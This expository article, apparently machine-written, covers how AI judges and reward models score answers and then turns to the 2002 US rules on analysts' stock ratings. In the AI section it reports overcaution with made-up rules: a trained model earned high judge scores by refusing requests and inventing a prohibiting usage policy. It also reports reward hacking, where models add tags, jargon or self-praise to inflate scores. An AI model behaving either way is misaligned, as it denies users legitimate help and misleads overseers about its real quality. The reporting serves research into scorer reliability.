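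The two methods gave significantly different results for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. The judge nearly always found fewer violations when the rule was part of the full list. In one exchange, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but flagged no violations when given all 57.

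Judges sometimes skip rules in a long list, but this is only part of the explanation. When Liao and colleagues required a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones. But the judges were more lenient in those individual verdicts than when they checked the same rules one at a time. Compared with asking only for an overall verdict, the requirement made three of the judges more consistent and two less consistent.

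The overall verdict conflicted with the one-at-a-time verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules and 40% to 80% with 57. Part of that growth may come from false flags adding up across rules. Suppose a judge that checks one rule at a time wrongly flags 2% of faultless exchanges on each rule, and these errors are independent. It would flag about 4% of faultless exchanges with two rules and 68% with 57. An overall verdict of "no violation" would then often be correct.

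This arithmetic doesn't explain why judges became more lenient on individual rules, though the leniency isn't always a mistake. The exchanges have no answer key, and a judge can reasonably interpret a rule to be concise differently when another rule asks for thoroughness. That justification is weaker for safety rules, yet all six judges were less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing unassigned objectives when it appeared in the full list.

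### Training against the scorer

The causes so far concern how a judge scores a fixed answer, but when developers use an AI judge or a reward model to train another model, the answers change too. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, and the scorer rates them. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. Features that high-scoring answers share become more frequent. If the scorer mistakenly rewards length as well as accuracy, the answers at first become both longer and more accurate. Once accuracy is hard to improve, the model can still raise its scores by writing longer answers.

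A useful way to write this, from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is

score = true quality + bias + noise.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant bias doesn't change the ranking, so bias causes trouble when it depends on something the model can change, such as length or tone. Bunched scores are a separate problem because one common algorithm compares each answer with others to the same prompt. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge adds nothing to the ranking of those answers if it gives them all the same score.

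The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they let a large reward model stand in for people as the "gold" standard and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers against an imitation, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. They called this overoptimisation. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the curve

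R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's original ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and stronger selection beyond that point makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, then checked it successfully with N up to 60,000.

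Ordinary random error can't cause the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the Bayesian formula above gives the expected true quality, with the score in place of the signal. Expected quality still rises with the score, but only by a fraction w of any gain. A fall requires either noise of an unusual form or errors that optimisation can exploit.

Scoring errors do the most damage when they affect the best answers. In a theoretical analysis, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that heavy optimisation leads to bad answers if the scorer ranks the top answers in the wrong order. A scorer that ranked only the top 10% correctly did almost as well as a perfect one. This is a problem for judges whose scores bunch near the top, because bunching makes the best answers hard to rank.

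More recent experiments with AI judges show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained a small Qwen model in eight of these settings. In six, the reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

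Other models learned to exploit scoring flaws that nobody had planted. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge model scored mathematics answers from 1 to 5, and the model in training learned to add brackets and HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on separate test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

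A stronger judge may only make the problem harder to see. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models trained with judges that scored answers immediately showed the familiar rise and fall in scores. Training with judges that reasoned first produced answers that the gold judge also scored highly, but the model earned those scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it and declaring the refusal appropriate. A small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A developer who checked the results only with AI judges would have concluded that the training had worked very well.

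### What "drift" can mean

If average scores rise over several months, either the answers or the judge may have changed. Overoptimisation changes the answers and can happen while the judge stays the same. A judge with fixed weights, prompt and settings doesn't drift, although its scores can vary randomly from run to run. When a judge seems to drift, someone has usually changed it. For example, a provider may have updated the model without changing its name, or a team may have edited the prompt.

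Researchers can tell the two apart by using a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current judge rescore such a set at regular intervals. The answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

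Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, pre-registered a test of the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. Three pairs of open models scored the same proposals for machine learning research. The table shows what changed when the newer version in each pair replaced the older one. The shift is in standard deviations of the scores, and the third column gives the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed.

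| Replacement | Shift in average score | Change in the top 30% | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Accuracy clearly improved only from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up, and only on two of the datasets.

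The new Mistral judge was more lenient on average, but its main failure was giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so the difference disappeared only in the final score. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and the same model's scores did not bunch together when it scored code reviews. A stock analyst might also describe a company's problems in detail and still rate its stock a buy to please a client, but the Mistral judge had no such incentive.

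## What did the 2002 analyst rules require, and how did stock ratings change?

Buys peaked at 74% of US brokers' stock ratings in mid-2000, when 2% were sells, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). This press release describes a study of 438,000 ratings that 463 brokers gave to more than 12,000 companies. Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006) later published the study as *Buys, holds, and sells*. Two ratings picked at random in mid-2000 would have been the same 61% of the time.

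Regulators were mainly worried about sell-side analysts' conflicts of interest. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes* (2002), many analysts worked for firms that also earned fees from the companies they rated, for instance by selling those companies' new shares to investors. At some firms, investment bankers supervised the analysts, or an analyst's pay depended on particular banking deals.

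Brokers already had to disclose some of these conflicts when they recommended a stock, but the rules had gaps. The New York Stock Exchange let a firm write that it "may own" options in a company, without saying whether it did. NASD, the brokers' own regulatory association, made firms disclose their options on a stock but not their ordinary shares in it. Neither body applied its rules to what analysts said on television. The rules also covered only conflicts, so someone reading a buy rating couldn't tell how many other stocks the broker had rated a buy.

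### What brokers had to publish

On 10 May 2002, the SEC approved NASD's Rule 2711 and similar amendments to the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 472. The NASD notice *SEC Approves Rule Governing Research Analysts' Conflicts of Interest* (2002) gives the full text of Rule 2711 and is now on the website of NASD's successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

The new rules required brokers to define every rating they used in each research report, and the definitions had to match the plain meaning of the words. For example, the SEC said that "hold" must mean hold, not "sell". An investor who knew that a broker used "hold" as a warning could allow for it, just as someone who knows Judge A's rule can subtract 2, but one who took the word literally would have kept the stock.

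Brokers also had to state in their reports what percentage of their ratings were buy, hold and sell. A broker with more than three rating levels had to sort its own labels into these three groups. The percentages covered the whole firm, so readers couldn't use them to tell whether one analyst was more generous than another. They had to be current as of the end of the latest calendar quarter, but a report published within 15 days of a quarter's end could use figures from the quarter before.

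For each of the three groups, brokers had to give the percentage of companies that had been investment banking clients in the past 12 months. Combining these percentages with the rating distribution tells a reader more than either does alone. Suppose a broker rates 60% of its stocks buy, 35% hold and 5% sell, and its banking clients make up 40% of the buys, 20% of the holds and none of the sells. Clients are then

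0.60 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.31

or 31% of all the companies it rates. It follows that 77% of clients have a buy rating, compared with 52% of the other companies. That gap doesn't prove bias, because companies that hire bankers to raise money may also have better prospects, but it would give an investor a reason to look more closely.

Once a broker had rated a stock for a year, its reports on that stock also had to include a chart of the daily closing price. The chart went back up to three years and showed each date when the broker had set or changed its rating or price target. Investors could use it to check whether a stock had risen after a buy rating, but only one stock at a time. The rules did not require brokers to publish an overall record of how their buy and sell ratings had performed.

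Neither rule set a target for the distribution of ratings. A broker could rate every stock a buy as long as its analysts believed those ratings and it published the percentage of buys. NASD treated a rating that contradicted the analyst's opinion as fraud. Any pressure to rate stocks more evenly was implicit, as the University of Michigan release notes, and came from having to show investors a high percentage of buys.

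From 9 July 2002, firms had to define their ratings consistently with the plain meaning of the words. From 9 September, they also had to disclose the distribution of their ratings, the banking client percentages and the price chart. The distribution figures were quarterly, so the first ones published showed ratings as of the end of June, and reports had to carry end-of-September figures from the middle of October. The rules' limits on bankers' influence over analysts took effect on the same two dates.

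### The rules in 2026

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015) announced Rule 2241, which replaced Rule 2711 in stages that September and December. The current text, FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, keeps all of the duties described above in almost the same wording.

The main addition is that a rating's definition must include its time horizon and any benchmark it is based on. The benchmark matters because in a rising market most stocks might gain 10% within a year, but they can't all beat similar companies.

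FINRA is now reviewing these rules. SIFMA, the brokers' main trade association, agreed in its letter to FINRA, *FINRA Regulatory Notice 25-06* (2025), that the rating history in the price chart is helpful, but asked that firms be allowed to present it in other ways, such as through a link. SIFMA also wanted to replace several specific conflict disclosures with a standard statement that the firm does business with the companies it rates and may own their shares. Firms would add details only where they judged a conflict to be material. This would bring back some of the conditional wording that the New York Stock Exchange allowed before 2002.

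FINRA's policy agenda of 12 October 2026 includes a plan to "streamline" the research rules. FINRA had held a roundtable in January and was still gathering views. None of its proposals pending with the SEC concerned analysts' research.

### Ratings from 2000 to 2026

The study by Barber and colleagues ends in June 2003. The table's recent figures come from the data company FactSet, which counts analysts' ratings on the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The count for 18 June 2026 is from *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies* (Butters, 2026), and the other recent counts are from earlier editions of the same article (FactSet, 2021; Butters, 2022; Butters, 2025). For the dates up to 2003, the hold column is the remainder after subtracting the buys and sells.

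| Date | Sample | Buy | Hold | Sell | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | 463 brokers | 74% | 24% | 2% | 0.93 |
| Mid-2002 | 463 brokers | 60% | 35% | 5% | 1.19 |
| End of 2002 | 463 brokers | 45% | 41% | 14% | 1.44 |
| June 2003 | 463 brokers | 42% | 41% | 17% | 1.49 |
| September 2021 | S&P 500 | 56.9% | 36.8% | 6.2% | 1.24 |
| September 2022 | S&P 500 | 55.6% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 1.24 |
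| December 2025 | S&P 500 | 57.5% | 37.7% | 4.8% | 1.20 |
| June 2026 | S&P 500 | 59.4% | 35.7% | 4.9% | 1.19 |

The entropy of brokers' ratings rose from 0.93 bits in 2000 to 1.49 in June 2003, close to the three-category maximum of 1.58, but had fallen to 1.19 by June 2026. Gondara and colleagues, who studied AI judges, converted entropy into an equivalent number of equally common categories. By that measure, brokers used 1.9 categories in 2000, 2.8 in 2003 and 2.3 in 2026. The chance that two randomly chosen ratings would match fell from 61% to 37% and then rose to 48%.

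Entropy is an average across all ratings, and a rare rating can carry far more information than a common one. A rating that makes up a share p of the total can carry at most −log₂ p bits. For a buy, that limit was 0.43 bits in 2000, 1.25 in June 2003 and 0.75 in June 2026. For a sell in June 2026, it was 4.4 bits, because analysts issued so few.

The two samples differ too much for an exact comparison. The earlier one covers more than 12,000 companies, including many small ones. FactSet's covers about 500 large companies with roughly 26 ratings each, so it gives far more weight to widely followed companies. If analysts tend to favour large, successful companies, part of the rise in buy ratings between 2003 and 2021 comes from the change in sample.

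FactSet's own figures avoid this problem, and they also show the share of buy ratings rising. It averaged 52.0% in the five years to September 2021 and 55.8% in the five years to June 2026, while the average share of sell ratings fell from 6.0% to 5.6%. Buy ratings rose from 57.5% of the total in December 2025 to 58.2% in March 2026 and 59.4% in June. At the end of May they made up 59.5%, the highest month-end share since at least 2010.

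### Was disclosure the cause?

Barber and colleagues attribute the fall in buy ratings after mid-2000 "at least in part" to Rule 2711, specifically to the publication of rating distributions. One of them, Reuven Lehavy, said in the University of Michigan release that the weakening economy and falling stock market probably contributed too.

The best evidence that the rules affected ratings is how quickly they changed when the rules took effect. The share of buy ratings fell by 14 percentage points in the two years to mid-2002, then by 15 points in the next six months, about four times as fast. The share of sell ratings rose by 3 points in those two years and by 9 points in the next six months.

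The falling market could also explain the change in ratings, since analysts usually become gloomier when prices drop. In *Aggregate Analyst Sentiment in the Long Run*, LeCompte concluded from the study's chart of ratings against the S&P 500 that analysts follow the market, since they were most optimistic when prices were high. LeCompte also points out that the sharp change in ratings in 2002 coincided with a steep market fall and the new disclosure rule.

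The size of the market's fall gives a rough test of this objection. The S&P 500 lost about 32% between mid-2000 and mid-2002, when buys fell by 14 points. It lost another 11% in the second half of 2002. If ratings had responded to prices as before, buys would have fallen by about 5 points in those six months, but they fell by 15. In the first half of 2003, the index rose about 11%, yet buys fell by another 3 points and sells rose by 3.

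This test assumes that analysts respond to prices promptly and in proportion. They may instead keep their buy ratings for a long time and then downgrade many stocks at once. If so, the downgrades in the second half of 2002 could reflect two years of accumulated losses. A delayed reaction might also explain why buy ratings kept falling in early 2003 while prices rose.

A later downturn suggests that a falling market by itself has only a modest effect on ratings. In the seven months to mid-September 2022, the S&P 500 again lost about 11%, earnings forecasts were falling and investors feared a recession. But the share of buys dropped only from 57.4% to 55.6%, as Butters reported, and sells were still slightly below their five-year average. The disclosure rules did not change during those months, so they can't have caused any of that drop. The comparison is limited because the 2022 decline was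 much shorter than the one that began in 2000 and the sample contains only large companies. Still, it makes the market alone a less likely cause of the 15-point fall in six months.

The timing is therefore reasonably good evidence that the 2002 rules affected ratings, but much weaker evidence that publishing the distribution caused the change. The plain-meaning requirement started only two months earlier, and the limits on bankers' influence started on the same dates as the disclosure duties. The rules also applied to all NASD members at once, so there was no similar group of US brokers for comparison.

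Brokers may have begun to adjust even earlier. The SEC published the proposed rules for comment in March 2002, and the first distributions that brokers had to print showed their ratings as of the end of June. A broker that wanted its first figures to look balanced had to change its ratings before then. If many did so, disclosure also caused some of the decline before mid-2002, and comparing ratings before and after that date understates disclosure's effect.

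The shares of buy, hold and sell ratings also changed in a way that fits the plain-meaning requirement. Between mid-2000 and mid-2002, buys lost 14 percentage points, of which holds gained 11 and sells gained 3. In the second half of 2002, buys lost another 15 points, of which sells gained 9 and holds gained 6. We would expect this if analysts had been using "hold" for stocks they thought investors should sell, and then had to call them "sell". But the totals don't track individual stocks, so we can't tell from them how many analysts moved a stock from hold to sell.

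Some brokers also changed their rating scales, many from five tiers to three. Institutional Investor reported that Morgan Stanley went from 64% buys and no sells to 33% buys and 22% sells within about a year, after a major overhaul of its rating system. A change like that raises the entropy of a broker's ratings, here from 0.94 to 1.53 bits, even if its analysts' opinions of the stocks stay the same.

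Madureira (2004) found that brokers generally became less optimistic after the new rules, with the biggest change at the ten firms in the Global Settlement, the 2003 enforcement agreement over biased research. Other brokers also had to publish the distribution of their ratings, so that requirement can't easily explain why these ten changed so much more. Barber and colleagues found only a small difference in the share of buy ratings between the settlement firms and the rest. The two findings are compatible because Barber and colleagues compared average levels over a period that began in 1996, while Madureira looked at the change after the rules.

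### The return of buys

Analysts' ratings in June 2026 were distributed almost as they were in mid-2002, just before disclosure began, though the samples differ. Buys, holds and sells made up 60%, 35% and 5% of ratings in mid-2002, and 59.4%, 35.7% and 4.9% in June 2026. Brokers kept publishing their distributions while buys became more common again, so disclosure isn't enough to keep a distribution balanced, whatever its effect in 2002.

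Disclosure may still have had an effect. Without it, buys might have climbed back to 74%, though we can't observe what would have happened. Or the effect may have been real but temporary. In 2002, analysts' conflicts were a public scandal, and a broker with very few sells had good reason to expect awkward questions. The same figure may attract little attention after twenty years as a routine part of every report.

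The form of the disclosure may have made this easier. A broker has to publish its own percentages, but not the industry average or its figures from earlier years. An investor who reads that a broker rates 60% of its stocks "buy" can't tell from the report whether that is unusual. If all brokers gradually issue more "buy" ratings, none of them will stand out, even to someone who compares their reports.

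A high share of buy ratings can also be honest. Rule 2241 allows a broker to define a buy by the return it expects over the next year, and in a strong market it may sincerely expect most of its stocks to reach that level. Its analysts would then be using the label in its plain meaning and disclosing the distribution correctly, even with most stocks rated the same. The rules make such a scale easier to interpret, but they don't require analysts to distinguish between the stocks they rate a buy.

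The scarcity of sell ratings is harder to explain by optimism about the market, because sells are rare even among the companies that analysts like least. In June 2026, consumer staples companies, such as food producers, had the lowest share of buy ratings of any sector in the S&P 500, according to Butters. Only 9% of their ratings were sells, while 43% were buys.

Some of the pressure against sell ratings comes from investors. Sallie Krawcheck, then head of the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein, told Institutional Investor that large investors had called to demand that she fire an analyst for putting a sell rating on a stock they owned. The 2002 rules require brokers to disclose how many of their buy ratings went to banking clients, but not which stocks their investor clients own.

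## What happened when brokers relabelled their rating scales?

Most large US brokers replaced their rating scales in 2002 and 2003. The old scales typically had five tiers: strong buy, buy, hold, underperform and sell. The new ones had three, often with names such as "overweight", "neutral" and "underweight", which amount to buy, hold and sell. According to *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* (Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2020), about 85% of analysts' ratings used a five-tier scale before the Global Settlement and less than 20% did afterwards. The share of brokers with three tiers rose from 32% in 2001 to more than 60% in 2003.

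The 2002 rules did not require three tiers, but a broker with five still had to sort its ratings into buy, hold and sell to publish their distribution. This was probably one reason to simplify.

Merging the strong buy and buy tiers discards information, though it doesn't change the published distribution, which counts both as buys. Suppose a broker rates 30% of its stocks strong buy, 35% buy, 33% hold and 2% sell (invented figures). Merging the top two tiers cuts the entropy of its ratings from 1.69 bits to 1.04. Even a perfectly balanced three-tier scale reaches only 1.58 bits, less than the broker's lopsided four-tier ratings. The previous section's table shows entropy rising between 2000 and 2003, but it leaves out this loss because it counts only buys, holds and sells.

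Ho and Harris studied brokers with three, four and five rating levels in *Market Reactions to Messages from Brokerage Ratings Systems*, and found that prices reacted more strongly when an analyst upgraded a stock to the highest level.

### Rating a stock against its sector

Many brokers also changed what they compared a stock with. Before 2002, brokers commonly used a buy rating to mean that the stock should beat the whole market, or they named no benchmark. Under many of the new scales, a buy meant that the stock should beat others in its sector, such as other banks or software companies.

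The benchmark affects how many buys a broker can honestly issue, since the stocks in a sector can't all beat its average. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues collected the rating definitions of 195 brokers from September 2002 to December 2014 for *Sell-Side Analysts' Benchmarks* (2019). The table shows what proportion of new ratings were buys and sells under each of the three most common benchmarks, calculated from their counts.

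| A buy means the stock should | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| Beat its sector | 39% | 12% |
| Beat the market | 44% | 7% |
| Reach a fixed return, often 10% or 15% | 51% | 7% |

When Kadan and colleagues compared ratings of the same companies and controlled for the broker's other characteristics, the odds of a buy were still about 26% lower with a sector benchmark than with a fixed return, and the odds of a sell were about 53% higher. Buys and sells meant something different under a sector benchmark, so these analysts weren't necessarily more pessimistic.

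The choice of benchmark may have mattered more than the number of tiers. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) lists the rating scales of the ten settlement firms and the 20 next largest brokers. Eighteen of these 30 brokers introduced a new three-tier scale in 2002 or 2003. All ten that used a sector benchmark had at least 15% sells in the second half of 2003, compared with two of the eight that used another benchmark.

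Seven of the ten brokers with sector benchmarks were settlement firms, which had other reasons to issue more sells. A sector benchmark gives analysts room to issue sells, but later moves to one had less consistent effects. Kadan and colleagues found five brokers that switched to a sector benchmark during the study period. Sells rose from 5% to 12% of ratings at one and from 3% to 17% at another, but the distribution did not clearly change at the other three.

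A rating relative to a sector also doesn't measure how good the sector is. The best stock in a failing industry can be rated a buy even if the analyst expects it to lose money. The working paper *Rating on a Curve* describes an extreme version, in which analysts rank only the stocks they cover. Suppose stocks A to E rise in quality, and one analyst covers A, B and C while another covers C, D and E. C is then the first analyst's strong buy and the second's sell. Raw rewards for AI answers have the same limitation, since they are comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

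In return, investors get a clearer signal about which stocks to choose within a sector. Kadan and colleagues simulated buying upgraded stocks and betting against downgraded ones in the same industry. After adjusting for risk, this earned 0.40% a month using ratings from brokers with a sector benchmark, compared with 0.12%, which could easily be chance, using ratings based on the market or a fixed return. The test favours sector ratings because it doesn't measure how well analysts predict which industries will do well.

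### The day of the switch

Eight of the ten settlement firms introduced new scales in 2002. Four of them switched on 8 September, the day before brokers had to start publishing their rating distributions. Each firm replaced all its ratings on a single day, so Madureira could compare the same analysts' ratings of the same stocks before and after the change.

At seven of the eight firms, less than 2% of stocks had an unfavourable rating the day before the switch. The new scales put between 18% and 28% of stocks in the lowest tier. These seven firms all adopted a sector benchmark. The table shows what happened to their old buys (including strong buys) and holds. Its figures are approximate because they combine the firms' results using rounded percentages.

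| Rating the day before | Became buy | Became hold | Became sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy (61% of stocks) | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| Hold (37% of stocks) | 2% | 50% | 48% |

Almost half of the old buys and almost half of the old holds moved down. About 94% of the stocks in the new sell category had been holds or buys a day earlier. With ratings grouped into three categories both before and after the change, the entropy of the seven firms' ratings rose overnight from about 1.05 bits to 1.54.

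The eighth firm, which defined its new ratings by expected total return, mostly merged its old tiers. It rated only 5% of its stocks a sell, and 96% of those had already been rated unfavourably. It is only one firm, but it shows that a broker could move to three tiers without rating many more stocks a sell.

The firms also stopped covering an average of 12% of their stocks when they switched. Dropping mainly the stocks they liked or disliked could have distorted the new distribution, but Madureira found that which stocks they dropped depended on a company's size and past performance, not its prospects. Newly covered stocks made up no more than about 1% of any new category, so the change came almost entirely from moving existing stocks down the scale.

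### Why prices barely moved

A stock's price normally falls sharply when a broker rates it a sell. In the year from July 2002, stocks that the settlement firms rated as sells on days other than those when they switched rating scales fell by an average of 4.8% relative to their industries over the three days around the announcement. On the switch days, hundreds of stocks became sells, but the average change for each firm's new sells ranged from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 2.0%, and none of these averages was clearly different from zero. Over the following six months, the new sells clearly lagged their industries at only one of the eight firms.

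Stocks in the new buy category gained 0.5% to 1.5% at five firms, but after six months they were no longer clearly ahead of their industries. At least 96% of them had already been rated buy, so investors learned little from the new rating.

Investors may have responded weakly to the sells because they already read "hold" as "sell". In a survey by Boni and Womack that Madureira cites, 79% of professional investors said they did so before the new rules. Replacing a label with a plainer one gives no new information to people who already know what the old one meant.

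Renaming in this sense can't be the whole explanation, because the firms left half of their holds unchanged. An investor who had read every hold as a sell should have learned something from that split. Stocks that went straight from buy to sell did not react differently either, though few investors can have been reading "buy" as "sell".

Investors may also have dismissed the downgrades as made only to satisfy regulators. Madureira's data can't separate this explanation from the first. The firms may also have sorted their stocks largely by information that was already public, so investors could have guessed many of the new ratings from past prices. In the six months before the switch, the new sells had lagged their industries by 2% to 12% on average, depending on the firm, while the new buys had beaten theirs by 5% to 13%.

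Switching the benchmark from the market to a stock's sector could also lower its rating. An analyst who expected a stock to beat the market but fall behind its sector would have to move it from buy to sell without changing any forecast. The switch also let firms downgrade many stocks without admitting that their old ratings had been wrong. One firm told readers that its new scale was "not directly comparable to our previous ratings system".

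The comparison with ordinary sell ratings probably exaggerates how little investors learned on the switch days. An analyst often downgrades a stock because of news, and the price responds to the news as well as to the rating. On a switch day, the firm rerated all its stocks because its scale had changed. Even so, the switch probably gave investors little new information about individual stocks.

### Why plain labels still help

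Even if experts learn nothing new from a clearer label, it helps small investors who take "hold" literally and would otherwise keep a stock the analyst expects to do badly.

Plain labels can help experts too if the old label covered stocks of different quality. Among the holds at the seven firms, about half became sells and half stayed holds. A professional who had treated every hold as a sell would have been wrong about half of them, at least by the firms' later classification. Readers can't undo this pooling by learning what the label usually means, but the firms could because their analysts could judge each stock again.

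Price responses to hold ratings after the switch suggest that the meaning of "hold" did change. Madureira looked at stocks that an analyst had either upgraded to hold or started covering with a hold. If analysts had meant "hold" literally, prices shouldn't have fallen. But in the year to June 2002, stocks given such ratings by settlement firms fell by an average of 1.4% relative to the industry. In the following year, leaving out the switch days, they rose by 1.2%.

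Hold ratings from other brokers came with a fall of 1.3% in the first of those years and 0.4% in the second. Madureira concludes that these brokers still seemed to use "hold" as a disguise for "sell". The evidence for that is weak, because the second fall was small enough to be chance. But the difference from the settlement firms was statistically significant, even though the plain-meaning requirement applied to both groups. A rule about labels may therefore not have been enough to change how investors read them.

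Stocks that analysts at the settlement firms downgraded from buy to hold still fell by 7.7% on average. This is consistent with the other findings, because a downgrade is bad news even when analysts use "hold" literally.

### Did analysts become less optimistic?

A broker can issue fewer buy ratings because its analysts have become less optimistic or because it now defines a buy more strictly. *Changes in Recommendation Rating Systems, Analyst Optimism, and Investor Response* (Tseng and Wilson, 2020) compared brokers that adopted a three-tier scale between May 2002 and the end of 2004 with brokers that did not. It studied ratings around mergers, initial public offerings and later share offerings, when analysts' conflicts of interest are strongest.

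Tseng and Wilson compared the years before 2002 with the years after 2003, leaving out the two years when most of the switching happened. For share sales, they counted a strong buy as a buy and a strong sell as a sell, so that merging tiers alone wouldn't look like a change in optimism. For mergers, they recorded whether the analyst upgraded or downgraded the buyer's stock within 90 days of the announcement.

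Optimism fell mainly at the brokers that had adopted three-tier rating scales. The drop was generally larger among analysts with the greatest conflicts of interest. After later share sales, investors also seemed to regard ratings from brokers that had switched as more objective.

The comparison can't establish that the new scale caused the change. Brokers chose whether to switch, and those that did may have been reforming their research in other ways. The settlement covered twelve firms after two more joined, and all but one switched to three tiers right after the reforms. Tseng and Wilson acknowledge that this makes it very hard to separate the effect of the scale from that of the settlement's other terms.

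Putting all the ratings on a three-tier scale also doesn't remove the effect of a new benchmark. Suppose an analyst expects eight of ten stocks to beat the market but only five to beat their sectors. A switch to a sector benchmark would cut the buys from eight to five, and the analyst would look less optimistic without changing any opinions. Tseng and Wilson also measured optimism in analysts' forecasts of earnings and growth. Those forecasts are a better test here, because relabelling a rating scale can't directly change them.

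Less optimism didn't necessarily make the ratings more useful. Tseng's doctoral thesis on the same reforms, *Analyst Investment Banking Incentives*, found no significant difference in how informative ratings were after the reforms, whether or not the analyst's broker had switched to three tiers. It also found a weaker link between past optimism and later share-sale business at brokers that switched. Analysts have less reason to issue optimistic ratings if those ratings bring in less business, but the new scale may not have caused the weaker link.

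### A new top category

When brokers removed "strong buy", analysts lost their way to single out a favourite stock, and many soon began to name a "top pick". A top pick is an optional label for a stock the analyst already rates a buy. An analyst can have only one at a time, usually names it between December and February, and lets it expire at the end of the year.

For example, in December 2012 a Barclays analyst covered eight gambling and leisure companies and rated five of them a buy. The analyst named one of the five, Penn National Gaming, as the top pick for 2013, without changing its rating, price target or earnings forecast. Someone who saw only the ratings would not have known which of the five the analyst liked best.

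Birru and colleagues searched the text of analysts' reports and found 3,563 top picks by 113 brokers between 1999 and 2016. The number rose from 5 in 2000 to 49 in 2003 and 200 in 2005, and averaged 267 a year from 2005 to 2016. Most came from brokers that had moved from five tiers to three. The timing suggests that top picks partly replaced the finer distinctions these brokers had given up, but brokers also use them for marketing and present them at conferences for large investors.

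Top picks replaced only a small part of the old top tier. At their peak in 2008, they made up 1.86% of the stocks that three-tier brokers rated a buy. Marking so few stocks adds at most 0.13 bits per buy rating, compared with 1 bit for an even split between "buy" and "strong buy". The label can still be very informative about the few stocks that get it.

The "top pick" label did help investors choose stocks. Birru and colleagues simulated a portfolio that bought each top pick a day after the announcement and held it until the label expired. The portfolio earned 1.33% a month after adjusting for the returns of similar stocks, compared with 0.51% for the same analysts' ordinary buys. The published version, *Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?* (Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2024), reports an abnormal return on top picks of 17.6% a year.

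The top picks still earned about 1.06% a month when the simulated investor waited five more trading days, so a burst of buying by investors who had just heard about the picks doesn't explain these returns. Among an analyst's buys, the stock with the highest forecast return was not significantly more likely to become the top pick than those ranked second, third or fourth. Analysts evidently knew something about their favourite stocks that neither the buy rating nor the price target conveyed.

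The new label also gave analysts another way to favour clients. A buy-rated stock was nearly twice as likely to become a top pick if the company had sold shares through the analyst's bank in the previous two years. Banks may simply tend to win business from promising companies, so Birru and colleagues compared the best-performing quarter of top picks with the worst. Clients were over-represented among the worst picks but not clearly among the best, which suggests that analysts chose some clients for business reasons.

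Investors as a whole seem to have spotted some of the weaker picks. The best quarter of picks rose 2.4% over the two days from the announcement, while the worst quarter rose only 0.6%, which could be chance. The researchers excluded those two days when they sorted the picks. Large institutions bought the good picks more heavily than the bad ones, but small investors did not distinguish between them.

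The disclosures introduced in 2002 are little help to those small investors. A top pick is also a buy, so a broker counts it among its buys when it publishes its rating distribution and the share of buys that went to banking clients. Top picks are such a small fraction of the total that a broker could choose only banking clients as its top picks with almost no change in these percentages.

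## Did stock ratings become more informative after the rules?

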